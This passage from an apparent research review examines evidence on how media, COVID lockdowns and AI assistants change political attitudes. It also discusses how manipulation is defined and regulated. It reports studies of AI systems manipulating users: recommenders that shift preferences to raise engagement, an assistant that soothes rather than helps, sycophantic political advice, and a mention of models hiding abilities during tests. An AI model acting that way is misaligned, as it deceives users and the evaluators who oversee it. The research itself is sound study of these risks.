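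**Equilibrium effects.** When one person leaves Facebook, their friends still see posts there and repeat them in conversation, and candidates still write their speeches with Facebook in mind. Similarly, people on Meta's chronological feed saw posts by friends whose own feeds still ran on the algorithm. A rollout study can capture the indirect effects that stay within a region, so its estimate should be larger if they reinforce the direct effect. Indirect effects could also work against the direct effect, as they seem to have done in American counties where 3G spread misinformation.

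None of the deactivation or feed experiments described here can settle this, however many people take part, because they compare individuals who live in the same society, where most people use the platform. Researchers would have to randomise whole communities, taking a platform away from everyone in some towns and no one in others.

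## What lockdowns can and cannot show

The COVID-19 lockdowns of spring 2020 changed the media habits of whole countries at once, which no deactivation experiment does. People who had to stay at home spent more time online, but they were also frightened, cut off from friends and at risk of losing their jobs, and they saw far more of their leaders on television. Lockdown studies are therefore much more useful for learning how fast political attitudes respond to a crisis than for learning what the media contributed.

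### Surveys interrupted by a lockdown

Most of the evidence comes from surveys that happened to be under way when a lockdown began. Survey firms email invitations in batches until they have enough answers, which can take weeks, so some people answer before the lockdown and others after it. Researchers then compare the two groups:

effect = (average answer after the lockdown began) − (average answer before)

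This difference is the effect of the lockdown only if the people who answered later were similar to those who answered earlier. They may not have been, because a lockdown can change who has time for surveys. A waiter whose restaurant has just closed might answer a survey he would normally ignore. Researchers must also assume that attitudes would have stayed the same without the lockdown, or that they can model how attitudes would have changed. If the earlier respondents saw the lockdown coming and had already reacted to it, the comparison misses part of the effect.

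*The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) used an online survey that ran from 2 March to 3 April 2020, with a target of 1,000 adults per country. Seven of the countries began a lockdown during the survey: Austria, Denmark, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. People who answered after their country's lockdown began were 4.1 to 4.3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the party of their prime minister or president. Their trust in government was higher by 2.4% to 3.2% of the full scale, and their satisfaction with democracy by 2.8% to 3.2%.

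If the standard deviation (SD) of answers about trust was around a quarter of the scale, trust rose by about 0.1 SD. Guriev and colleagues attributed a fall in confidence of similar size, 0.13 SD, to full 3G coverage. A crisis therefore seems able to move such attitudes within days about as much as mobile internet did over years.

The people who answered before lockdown were similar to those who answered after it began in age, education, other background characteristics, interest in politics and left–right position. Bol and colleagues take the similarity in left–right position as evidence both that the groups were comparable and that lockdowns did not change ideology. It can't fully support both conclusions, because the second holds only if the groups had the same views to begin with.

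*Rallying in fear?* (Eggers and Harding, 2022) uses a much shorter window. The polling company YouGov was running a survey on 23 March 2020, the day Boris Johnson announced the UK lockdown, so the paper compares answers given before and after the announcement on the same day. Little else is likely to change in a few hours, although people who answer surveys late in the evening may differ from those who answer at lunchtime. The announcement seems to have made people more supportive of the government's response but also more concerned about the pandemic. Support rose most among those who had been least supportive, and concern among those who had been least concerned.

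People may have become more concerned because they took the lockdown as evidence of danger. *UK public view COVID-19 as a threat because of lockdowns* (2021) describes two surveys by psychologists at the universities of Cardiff, Bath and Essex, who concluded that many people thought the threat must be severe if the government was taking such drastic measures. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a lockdown from the effect of fear, even when researchers know exactly when the lockdown was announced.

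### Did lockdowns raise trust, or did the virus?

Bol and colleagues think people saw that lockdowns were necessary and rewarded the governments that ordered them. But some governments gained support before they had done much. Italy announced Europe's first national lockdown on 9 March 2020, while a survey of 5,303 people was under way in France, Germany, Poland and Spain. *Crisis signaling* (De Vries, Bakker and colleagues, 2021) found that people in these countries supported their own governments more after Italy's announcement. The result held among answers given before each country's own lockdown.

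De Vries and colleagues argue that Italy's lockdown alerted people elsewhere to the danger, and that anxious people rallied around whoever was in charge. But the survey began on 5 March, only four days before the lockdown was announced, which is too late to show whether support was already rising.

Schraff, in *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic*, more directly challenges the idea that lockdowns raised trust. He used a Dutch household survey from March 2020 and found that the apparent effect of lockdown came from a trend that had begun earlier. In his view, people turned to their political institutions out of shared anxiety as infections rose exponentially.

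An exponential rise is a problem for this design because researchers often assume that attitudes would have followed a straight line without the lockdown. Suppose that 50% of people trust the government on Monday, 51% on Tuesday, 53% on Wednesday and 57% on Thursday, when a lockdown begins. Suppose also that the lockdown has no effect, and the daily increase would have doubled anyway, from 1 to 2 to 4 points. A straight line fitted to the first three days predicts 54.3% for Thursday, so a researcher who used it would wrongly conclude that the lockdown had raised trust by 2.7 points.

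Bol and colleagues did control for a linear trend and for the number of deaths. Neither had a statistically significant association with support, and they take this as evidence that people were not reacting to the pandemic itself. However, deaths lag infections by weeks, so they are a poor measure of how frightened people were in March. Better evidence for their conclusion is that they found no similar effect of closing schools or workplaces, and almost none when they assigned lockdowns to random dates 1,000 times. A steady rise in trust should have affected some of those comparisons too. But infections were accelerating when the real lockdowns began, which was not true of most of the random dates, so the random-date test does not rule out Schraff's explanation.

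Another Dutch study reached the opposite conclusion from Schraff's. In *Dutch COVID-19 lockdown measures increased trust in government and trust in science*, Oude Groeniger and colleagues applied difference-in-differences to survey data going back to December 2017 and estimated that the lockdown measures raised trust in government by 18%. Part of the difficulty is that studies define the Dutch lockdown differently. Oude Groeniger and colleagues date the measures to mid-March, while Bol and colleagues date the lockdown to 24 March. A later study of politicians' tweets, discussed below, counts the Netherlands as a country that had no lockdown.

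*Who rallies around the flag?* (Hegewald and Schraff, 2022) uses interviews with the same Dutch people before and during the first wave. This avoids comparing different people, but it can't separate the effects of the lockdown from those of the virus, because people experienced both between interviews.

The best attempt to separate the effects of lockdown from those of the virus comes from northern Italy. In late February 2020, the government locked down 11 municipalities where doctors had happened to find the first cases. Later epidemiological work suggests that the virus was about as common just outside this zone, so people on either side of the boundary faced a similar risk, but only those inside were under lockdown. *Breaking Down the Lockdown* (Biliotti, Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues, 2023) compared 2,005 tweets from inside the zone with 31,312 from outside, mostly from neighbouring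 towns. Under lockdown, people wrote more negatively about politics and expressed more uncertainty about politics and health.

This contradicts the idea that lockdowns make people think better of politicians, but the situations were different. People in one of the first towns in Europe to be locked down may feel singled out, whereas a national lockdown applies to everyone. The tweets also came from only 1,277 accounts, and the tone of someone's tweets is a different measure from their answer to a survey question about trust.

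*When Distrust Goes Viral* reports a randomised experiment from June 2020 that also found a negative effect on trust, but from thinking about the pandemic rather than from lockdown. Some participants answered questions about COVID-19 before questions about institutions, and others answered them in the reverse order. Those asked about COVID-19 first expressed less trust in politicians, the media and the European Union. The crisis had lasted for months by then, so this result doesn't show that Bol and colleagues were wrong about March.

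Any early rise in trust did not last. *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* describes research in which trust in Austria's government returned almost to normal within a few months. *How the COVID-19 pandemic has affected political trust*, from the University of Oldenburg, reports that average trust in German political institutions rose from 2.37 to 2.55 on a four-point scale in the first year but later fell considerably. *A longitudinal study of decreased trust during the corona pandemic*, by van der Heijden and Oberman, reports that the share of people in the Netherlands who trusted the government fell from 69% to 29% in a year and a half. A researcher who surveyed people only in March 2020 would have got the long-run direction of trust wrong.

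### Polarization fell in some places and rose in others

A crisis could bring rival parties together or give them something new to fight about. *Affective Polarization in the Face of Crisis* (Galais and Balinhas, 2025) reviews studies that found each effect. Boxell, Conway, Druckman and Gentzkow (2021) found that affective polarization fell in the United States when the pandemic began. Jungkunz (2021) found that it rose in Germany, particularly among supporters of the far-right AfD.

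*Political polarization dynamic during the covid-19 in developed countries* (Luksic, Chaves Ferreira and Brousseau, 2024) studies politicians instead of voters. It measures how easily a single word or two-word phrase identifies a tweet as coming from the government or the opposition. A score of 50% means that the two sides are indistinguishable, and the average across the nine countries was about 57%. In countries that locked down, the score fell by up to 3.5 percentage points compared with Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden, which the paper counts as having no lockdown. The largest fall is half the average 7-point distance from 50%, so for a short time politicians sounded much more alike.

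The effect had disappeared by the fifth week. Even at its largest, in the third week, it was significant only at the 10% level, and there were only three comparison countries. Luksic and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at tweets about COVID-19, which suggests that the effect did not come just from politicians spending more time on a shared topic. But politicians can tone down their language without liking each other any better, and their supporters may not notice.

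Spain eased its lockdown region by region in 2020, so Galais and Balinhas could compare people whose restrictions had been eased with people still under strict lockdown. They had surveyed the same people in 2019. They estimate that easing reduced affective polarization by seven percentage points, and attribute this to people seeing less disagreement between the parties.

Polarization fell both when the crisis began in the United States and when restrictions eased in Spain. Both results make sense if people respond mainly to whether politicians cooperate, because parties can agree on imposing restrictions and later on lifting them. The Spanish result has other possible explanations. People could see their friends again, and if regions with fewer infections reopened first, their residents also had less to fear. Averages can also hide differences between people here. During the pandemic, polarization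 in Spain increased among people who thought the government was handling the crisis extremely well or extremely badly.

### Why a lockdown is a poor instrument for media use

People under lockdown also spent less time at work and with friends and more time on their phones, and those in Spain who became less polarized may have been spending less time online. Dividing the change in attitudes by the change in time online would not give a valid estimate of the effect of media use. Using lockdown as an instrument in this way requires the exclusion assumption that lockdown affected attitudes only through time online, which is clearly false.

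The error can reverse the sign of the result. In an invented example, a lockdown raises internet use, and each extra hour online per day lowers trust in the government by 4 points. Fear, isolation, job losses and the prime minister's television appearances together raise trust by 5 points. Half the population has good broadband and half has poor.

| | Poor broadband | Good broadband | Whole country |
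|---|---|---|---|
| Extra hours online per day | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Effect of extra time online on trust | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Effect of everything else | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Total change in trust | +4 | +2 | +3 |

A researcher who knows only the national figures would divide 3 by 0.5 and conclude that an extra hour online raises trust by 6 points. The true effect is −4. In general, the estimate is

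true effect of media + (effect of everything else ÷ change in media use)

which here is −4 + 5 ÷ 0.5, or 6. Surveying more people doesn't reduce this error. It gets worse when the lockdown changes media use only a little, because the researcher then divides the effect of everything else by a smaller number. The same applies to any event that changes several things at once, including the launch of an AI product in the middle of an election campaign.

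Researchers could try to control for fear and job losses, but these may depend on media use. Someone who reads alarming posts all day may become more afraid, and controlling for that fear would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to estimate. Feeds in April 2020 were also unusually full of news about the virus, so even a perfect estimate of the effect of an extra hour online that month might not apply to an ordinary year.

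It is also hard to say when media use began to change, since many people stayed at home before their government told them to. *Socio-Economic Attitudes in the Era of Social Distancing and Lockdowns* examines surveys from before and after lockdowns in France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. It attributes increases in loneliness and economic insecurity to the pandemic and social distancing, not to the lockdowns. If people were already lonely and at home before the lockdowns, they had probably also started spending more time online.

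One way to separate the effects of the virus from those of the lockdown is to compare neighbouring places that reopened at different times. *Impact of COVID‐19 lockdowns on mental health* does this with England and Scotland, which locked down together in March 2020 but eased restrictions on different dates. This still can't isolate the effect of media use, because people who are free to go out see more of their friends and also spend less time online.

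A better approach would be to compare places with good and poor broadband under the same lockdown. In the example, trust rises by 2 points where broadband is good and by 4 where it is poor, and time online rises by half an hour more where it is good. Dividing the difference in trust (−2 points) by the difference in time online (0.5 hours) gives the correct answer, −4 points per hour, because everything else affected both places equally and cancels out.

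In reality it might not cancel out. People with good broadband can more easily work from home, so fewer of them may lose their jobs. If this makes trust rise by 3 points instead of 2 in places with good broadband, the estimate shrinks from −4 to −2. Good broadband is also more common in cities, where the virus often spread first. Researchers would therefore need to compare places with similar jobs and infection rates, and check that attitudes there had been changing in the same way before the pandemic. Ideally, the difference in broadband would come from something like steep terrain, which Lelkes and colleagues used.

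### Infections, social media and the far right

Davidson, Hagemeister and Lall (2022), in *Did COVID-19 Boost Populism?*, come closest to linking the pandemic, social media and support for the far right. They studied 792 regions of France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom from February to June 2020. They used super-spreader events, in which many people caught the virus at once, as an instrument for infections, and argue that the timing of these events was largely due to chance. For each region, they counted events elsewhere within 800 kilometres and the previous 60 days, giving more weight to nearer ones. They also controlled for how strict each country's lockdown was.

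When infections rose in a region, Twitter users there mentioned, liked and retweeted right-wing populists more often. Other parties and leaders received less engagement, so the result doesn't simply reflect more time on Twitter. Davidson and colleagues also used surveys from the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, which they suggest point to greater social media use and anxiety as important reasons.

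The evidence for social media's role is much weaker than the evidence about infections, because the super-spreader events produced chance variation in infections but not in social media use. Frightened people may have spent more time on social media and also become more sympathetic to populists, without one causing the other. More engagement on Twitter also doesn't necessarily mean more supporters, because existing supporters may have posted more and some mentions were probably hostile. Davidson and colleagues cite research that found no increase in support for populists in European polls during the pandemic.

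Researchers found an effect on votes in the first round of the French municipal elections in March 2020, when the far-right National Rally did better in places close to super-spreader events. Fear of infection may have kept other parties' supporters at home, which would have raised the National Rally's share without anyone changing their mind. The extra time people spent online during the lockdown cannot explain the result, because the vote took place on 15 March, two days before France locked down.

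## Telling learning, preference change and manipulation apart

Suppose four people who use the same AI assistant stop supporting a plan for a tram line. Anna learned from the assistant that the cost really has doubled. Ben believes a much higher figure that the assistant made up by mistake. Carla used the assistant to plan weekend drives and now enjoys driving so much that she no longer wants a tram. Dev lost his enthusiasm because the assistant, which a car maker secretly sponsors, kept mentioning tram accidents while helping him with other things. A survey would record the same change of attitude in all four. Researchers could estimate the average effect precisely and still not know how much of it was learning, error, preference change or manipulation.

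These explanations also overlap. Manipulation can work by giving people false beliefs or by changing what they want. Dev may now overestimate the danger of trams, or he may just feel uneasy about them. No single test is decisive, so researchers need several.

### Five tests

One test is whether attitudes follow real events. If the cost of the tram falls again and the assistant reports it, Anna's support should recover. Dev's attitude should depend more on what the sponsor wants than on how many accidents there are. Researchers need a record of events from outside the medium under study, and the events must differ between places or over time. The test can miss manipulation that works by selecting true information. If a news channel reports every scandal in one party and none in the other, its viewers' attitudes will follow real scandals closely, but the viewers will have a false picture of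 which party is more corrupt.

Researchers can also correct a false belief, or disclose who was behind a message, and see whether the effect survives. Ben should change his mind when he hears the right figure, but Carla should not, since she has no false belief to correct. Dev may discount what he heard about accidents once he knows who the sponsor is. For a fair test, researchers would choose at random who gets the correction or disclosure, and check that people believed it. But disclosure can also undo the effect of true information. If Anna found out about the car maker, she might stop believing the correct cost, which would make it look as though she had been manipulated. And some manipulation, such as guilt trips, works even when people can see it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) therefore treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that can backfire.

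Another approach is to ask people whether, on reflection, they endorse the change. This respects their judgement, but the influence may have altered that judgement too. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health is easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied. She endorses the change, although it would have horrified her at the start.

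Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too much, suggest this problem is real. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Schneier reports in *AI Chatbots and Trust* that participants rated sycophantic answers as more trustworthy than balanced ones and could not tell which were objective.

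Researchers could instead ask people beforehand which changes they would accept. That protects Alice, but it also lets people reject in advance anything they might later learn. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Charlie endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. If the chatbot serves only his initial wishes, it may encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

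A natural experiment can show whether an effect reverses when exposure ends, if exposure ends for some people and researchers follow them for long enough. But reversal is ambiguous, since Anna may support the tram again next year because she has forgotten the cost. Persistence is no easier to interpret, and in some circumstances the most harmful influence lasts longest.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023), in *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, show why. In their model, an online platform offers products to a user who learns about quality by trying them. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that something such as an attractive appearance or a delayed cost temporarily hides their faults. The gloss wears off at rate ρ, and the user then discovers the fault at rate γ, so a user who keeps buying a glossy bad product takes 1/ρ + 1/γ on average to find out. That is two weeks if each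 stage takes a week on average, but 53 weeks if the gloss lasts a year and the second stage still takes a week.

Acemoglu and colleagues then let the platform learn from other people's data which products are glossy, without the user realising that it knows. When gloss fades quickly, this knowledge benefits users, because the platform mostly steers them to better products. When gloss lasts, the platform gains more by steering them to glossy products, and users end up worse off. A larger choice of products then harms users further, because the platform has more glossy ones to pick from. If a researcher checked after two weeks, it is in this harmful case that they would find a stable and apparently satisfied preference.

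The last test is whether the change always serves the influencer's interest. Dev's assistant would look suspicious if its remarks about trams became more favorable as soon as a tram builder took over the sponsorship. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists four features to examine: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A recommender system, for example, may have an incentive to make its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged.

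To apply this test, researchers must know what the influencer wants, and preferably see it change. Even then, a benefit to the influencer doesn't prove manipulation. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the platform's profits rise whether its knowledge helps or harms users. An assistant can also mislead people in ways that benefit nobody, as one did with Ben.

### What the tests suggest about 3G

The fall in confidence in government after 3G arrived appears to have tracked real events. Guriev and colleagues found that actual corruption incidents made people perceive more corruption only where they had 3G, and that in the least corrupt countries 3G raised approval of the government. A medium that simply made people cynical should have lowered approval everywhere. The change also served the interests of no obvious influencer, since even populists lost votes once they were in power.

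We have no comparable evidence for the other tests. Nobody gave randomly chosen 3G users corrections of false stories or asked them whether they were glad to have changed their minds, and networks rarely disappear once built.

Learning therefore most plausibly explains much of the fall in confidence, though false stories probably contributed. If so, many people's preferences may not have changed, because they always wanted an honest government and have only learned that theirs takes bribes. The European election results fit this explanation less well, because only the populists gained.

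### When is it acceptable to change someone's preferences?

People change each other's preferences all the time, and much of this change is welcome. A good music teacher, for example, gives pupils new tastes. Franklin and colleagues therefore distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation based on what people want for their own preferences.

Franklin and colleagues call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences change, such as wanting to form one's tastes by trying things rather than through advertising aimed at moments of weakness. Franklin and colleagues argue that this process matters even when people approve of the result. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to subliminal influence because it prevents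 people from correctly understanding why they want what they want. He accepts learning and deliberate work on one's own character, but not induced addiction.

Franklin and colleagues conclude that people have strong reason to want influences on their preferences to be non-manipulative, serve their interests and help them towards their own goals. In the tram example, Carla's change would probably meet these conditions if she asked for help with planning drives and nobody was trying to put her off public transport. Dev's change would not meet them, even if he turned out to enjoy driving.

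The distinction helps less in difficult cases. Many philosophers and economists appeal to the preferences a person would have with full information, no pressure and plenty of time to think. Franklin and colleagues reply that this standard is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their truest preferences emerge when they are emotional and caught up in events. They also warn against letting a weak meta-preference automatically override a strong ordinary one. They offer no rule for weighing the two, and they leave future research to establish when preference change is ethically and legally acceptable.

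### Penalising departures from a baseline

Engineers who train a recommender system need a measure they can calculate. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed predicting how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender and under a trusted baseline, then training the new recommender to keep the difference small.

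They describe a user's preferences at time t by a list of numbers, u_t, and each item by a matching list, x_t. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the value the user gets from the item, which they call engagement. If b_t stands for the preferences the user would have had under the baseline, the distance between the two developments is

D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t − x_t · b_t]

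where x_t is the item the user picks under the new recommender, E is the average over chance and the sum runs over all the steps. D is large when people enjoy what they are choosing now but would not have enjoyed it under the baseline.

Suppose a user's interest in sport and politics would have been (0.7, 0.3) under the baseline and is (0.2, 0.9) under the recommender. The user picks an item that is entirely about politics, (0, 1). Its value to the user is 0.9 now and would have been 0.3 under the baseline, so this step adds 0.6 to D. But D includes only the items people pick, so if the recommender shows this user nothing but politics, D doesn't measure their lost interest in sport.

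Carroll and colleagues used two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other, which they call natural preference shifts, is how preferences would develop if the recommender picked items at random. The recommender then maximises

engagement now + ν₁ × (engagement under initial preferences) + ν₂ × (engagement under random-feed preferences)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set how much each baseline matters. Rewarding engagement under a baseline has the same effect as penalising D, because D is the gap between engagement now and engagement under that baseline.

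The test used simulated users, since nobody can observe the true preferences of real ones. The table gives average total engagement, measured by each set of preferences. The myopic recommender maximises immediate engagement, while the long-horizon ones plan ahead.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
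| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender achieved the most engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Users' choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty removed most of this effect but reduced current engagement by about 30%. Part of the improvement is guaranteed, because the penalty rewards high scores in the last two columns.

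A company could not observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the manipulative one. For the unpenalised long-horizon recommender trained with this model, the three scores totalled 3.36, but the model estimated 7.17. For the penalised version it was nearly right (15.15 against 15.52). This would worry an auditor trying to rule out a large influence, because the estimate was too high by the most where the influence was greatest. Real users would be harder to model, because the simulation assumed a known rule for how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues also deliberately set up the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded.

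The main objection is that no baseline is neutral. A recommender that protects initial preferences treats a new interest in opera as damage, and Carroll and colleagues do not want a system that keeps people as they are. A random feed also influences people. If nine-tenths of the videos on a site are about conspiracies, most of a random feed will be too. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the preferences of someone who could see and absorb everything available, but no such person exists, so they offer the random feed as an approximation. They describe their baselines as a cautious list of changes they trust, which means some harmless changes missing from the list will inevitably be penalised.

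Carroll and colleagues make the objection more general in their 2024 paper on changing preferences. They imagine a system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob never wants to see conspiracies now, but he would always want to see them after converting. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at the time, converting him loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, for a total of 800 over ten steps. Scoring every step by his initial preferences prevents this, but the same rule would keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he started out as one.

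"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either permits influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that in many situations the system could do nothing. The paper also points out that the same mathematics can describe a change we would welcome. If we replace "conspiracy theorist" with "music lover", the numbers stay the same but our judgement reverses, so we can't always tell from the formal structure alone whether an influence is good.

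A baseline is still useful for measurement. Researchers can estimate how much an assistant changes preferences compared with a search engine, last year's version of the assistant, and no assistant, and report all three estimates. The estimates may differ and all be correct. Deciding which difference matters, and whether it is bad, requires a judgement beyond the measurement.

### Does political advice follow the facts or the user?

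An assistant may influence people by telling them what they hope to hear. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that has better information than the user about a fact that matters to the user. The AI's objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

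The effects depend on whether users anticipate this. Sophisticated users expect the tilt and correct for the part they can predict. They still learn less than they could, because the AI also makes its messages less responsive to the facts, and users can't recover information that the messages don't contain. Users who underestimate the incentive mistake accommodation for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs, and they become more polarized and more radical. Better-informed users get more informative advice with less tilt. Sophistication has mixed effects because it helps people interpret advice but can make the advice itself worse.

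The tilt does most damage when people's preferences and beliefs conflict. For example, someone may favour a higher minimum wage but suspect that it would cost many jobs. An accommodating assistant can talk this person out of a doubt that may be well founded. It does less damage to someone who already believes that no jobs would be lost, because that person has less doubt to begin with. The usual worry about echo chambers, by contrast, is mainly about people whose preferences and beliefs already agree.

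It also suggests how to audit an assistant. Egorov and Sonin show that it is enough to vary what the user says they want and what they say they already believe, as long as the two vary separately, and see whether the advice changes. Auditors don't have to change the facts themselves, which they couldn't do for a question like how many jobs a minimum wage eliminates.

It may seem surprising that this can work, so here is a simplified example, which is not their model. The question is how many jobs a policy would cost. Assume that users end up halfway between their prior belief and the assistant's estimate, and that the assistant knows this. It picks its estimate so that the user's final belief gives 70% weight to the truth and 30% to what the user would like to be true. Its estimate is then

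estimate = 1.4 × truth + 0.6 × wish − 1 × prior belief

The auditor can't vary the truth, but can pose as users with different wishes and prior beliefs. When the stated wish rises by 10 jobs, the assistant's estimate rises by 6. When the stated prior rises by 10, the estimate falls by 10, because the assistant adjusts it to offset the user's prior. In this example, the formula's weights on truth, wish and prior must add up to 1, since an assistant has no reason to shade its estimate when all three agree. The weight on the truth is therefore 1 − 0.6 + 1, or 1.4. It would be 2 for an assistant that ignored wishes, so this one is 70% as responsive to the facts as it should be.

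The calculation depends on having the right model of the assistant. If the assistant simply repeated users' beliefs, its estimate would rise with the stated prior, and the auditor would need a different formula. Either way, the auditor must separate users' wishes from their beliefs. *AI Pandering* (2026) used AI-driven conversation partners with varied political personas to test whether ChatGPT and Grok presented different political realities to users with different ideologies. An ideology usually includes both wishes and beliefs, so an assistant that answers a conservative and a liberal differently may be flattering them, or it may be addressing what each is likely to have got wrong.

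An assistant can be sycophantic and still leave people better informed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that sycophancy made AI advice less depolarizing, but that the information in the advice generally outweighed this effect. In the paper's simple model, two users start with opposite beliefs and the AI is biased toward sending each a message that supports their side, yet their choices still move closer together on average. So evidence that an assistant tilts its answers does not show that it leaves users further from the truth than they would have been without it.

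### How the law and companies define manipulation

Regulators and AI companies have to decide what counts as manipulation. The European Union addresses it in a binding ban, Article 5 of the AI Act (the EU's main law on artificial intelligence), and in a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code shows developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with other parts of the Act. Its safety section, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that these developers must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets what it calls an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation.

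| | What counts | What someone must show | Who must show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision | That people made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to | The authority enforcing the ban |
| EU code of practice | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | That the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, before the model goes on the market | The developer |
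| Google DeepMind | A model's ability to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts, leading to severe harm | That the model is below the threshold or, if it isn't, that safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable | The company itself |

The ban comes closest to the definition of manipulation used here because it concerns techniques that impair judgement. It covers techniques that either aim to do this or have this effect, but it also uses the word "purposefully", which the Act does not define. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written when the law was still a draft, suggests that an AI system acts with intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This test would distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident without requiring the system to have anything like a human mind.

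The requirement about decisions is causal, so an authority could realistically prove it only for a group. Suppose that in a randomised trial 15% of an assistant's users take out a risky loan, compared with 10% of people without the assistant. If the assistant put nobody off borrowing, a third of the users who borrowed did so because of it, but we could not tell which ones. The authority would still have to show that the technique was manipulative and that the loans did significant harm.

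EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act and new transparency rules on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect a few days earlier added two prohibitions to Article 5, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The amendment left the ban on manipulation in place.

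The code puts the burden of proof on the developer, and does so earlier, before the model is released. Developers must test the model rigorously, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and guard against the model hiding its abilities during tests. They must also define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. In most cases, independent evaluators must test the model too. But the code sets no maximum effect size, and developers may express the estimated risk in words such as "moderate". It also lists persuasion among the means of manipulation, without limiting this to dishonest persuasion. The code does not explain what "distortion" means, so it is unclear whether a model that persuades millions of people with accurate arguments would count as manipulating them.

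Google DeepMind's threshold for "manipulative capabilities" has a similar gap, because it gives no number for a substantial change in beliefs. It counts only harm beyond what people could do without generative AI. Lower "alert thresholds" are meant to warn the company before a model reaches the main one. Before releasing a model that has reached the main threshold, the company must produce a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company itself decides whether it is, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Companies also disagree about whether such a threshold belongs in a safety framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its own framework in April 2025.

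Google DeepMind's research distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation more clearly than its threshold does. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes rational persuasion as using facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, and manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. DeepMind's researchers separately measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how often it changes people's minds. Both measures are necessary because a model may constantly use flattery and fear without changing anyone's mind, or change many minds with good evidence. The count of tactics is more relevant to the EU's ban, which concerns techniques, while the threshold depends more on how far people's beliefs and behaviour change.

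All three definitions depend on harm, and none requires anyone to find out whether people's preferences have changed. Suppose an assistant used by millions works arguments for lower taxes into conversations about recipes and homework, and this gradually changes what users want from government. Most people would call this manipulation. The ban might not apply, because it is hard to show that a change in someone's views on tax caused significant harm. Google DeepMind's threshold would require harm on a severe scale. The code seems the most likely to cover the case, because it includes the distortion of beliefs across large populations and mentions people who are unaware of the influence. Even so, the developer would judge whether the risk was acceptable.

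## Experiments on persuasion by AI assistants

In most experiments on AI persuasion, a participant states a view, discusses it for a few minutes with a chatbot instructed to change it, and then states their view again. These experiments measure how persuasive a conversation is once it takes place. Researchers have to watch people use an assistant for weeks to find out what happens when it slips arguments into everyday conversations about other things, as in the example of lower taxes. One team did this in 2026 and found a far smaller effect.

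### One conversation about an election or a policy

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They marked their preference before and after the conversation on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). The chatbots moved the two groups 2.9 points apart. The corresponding gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

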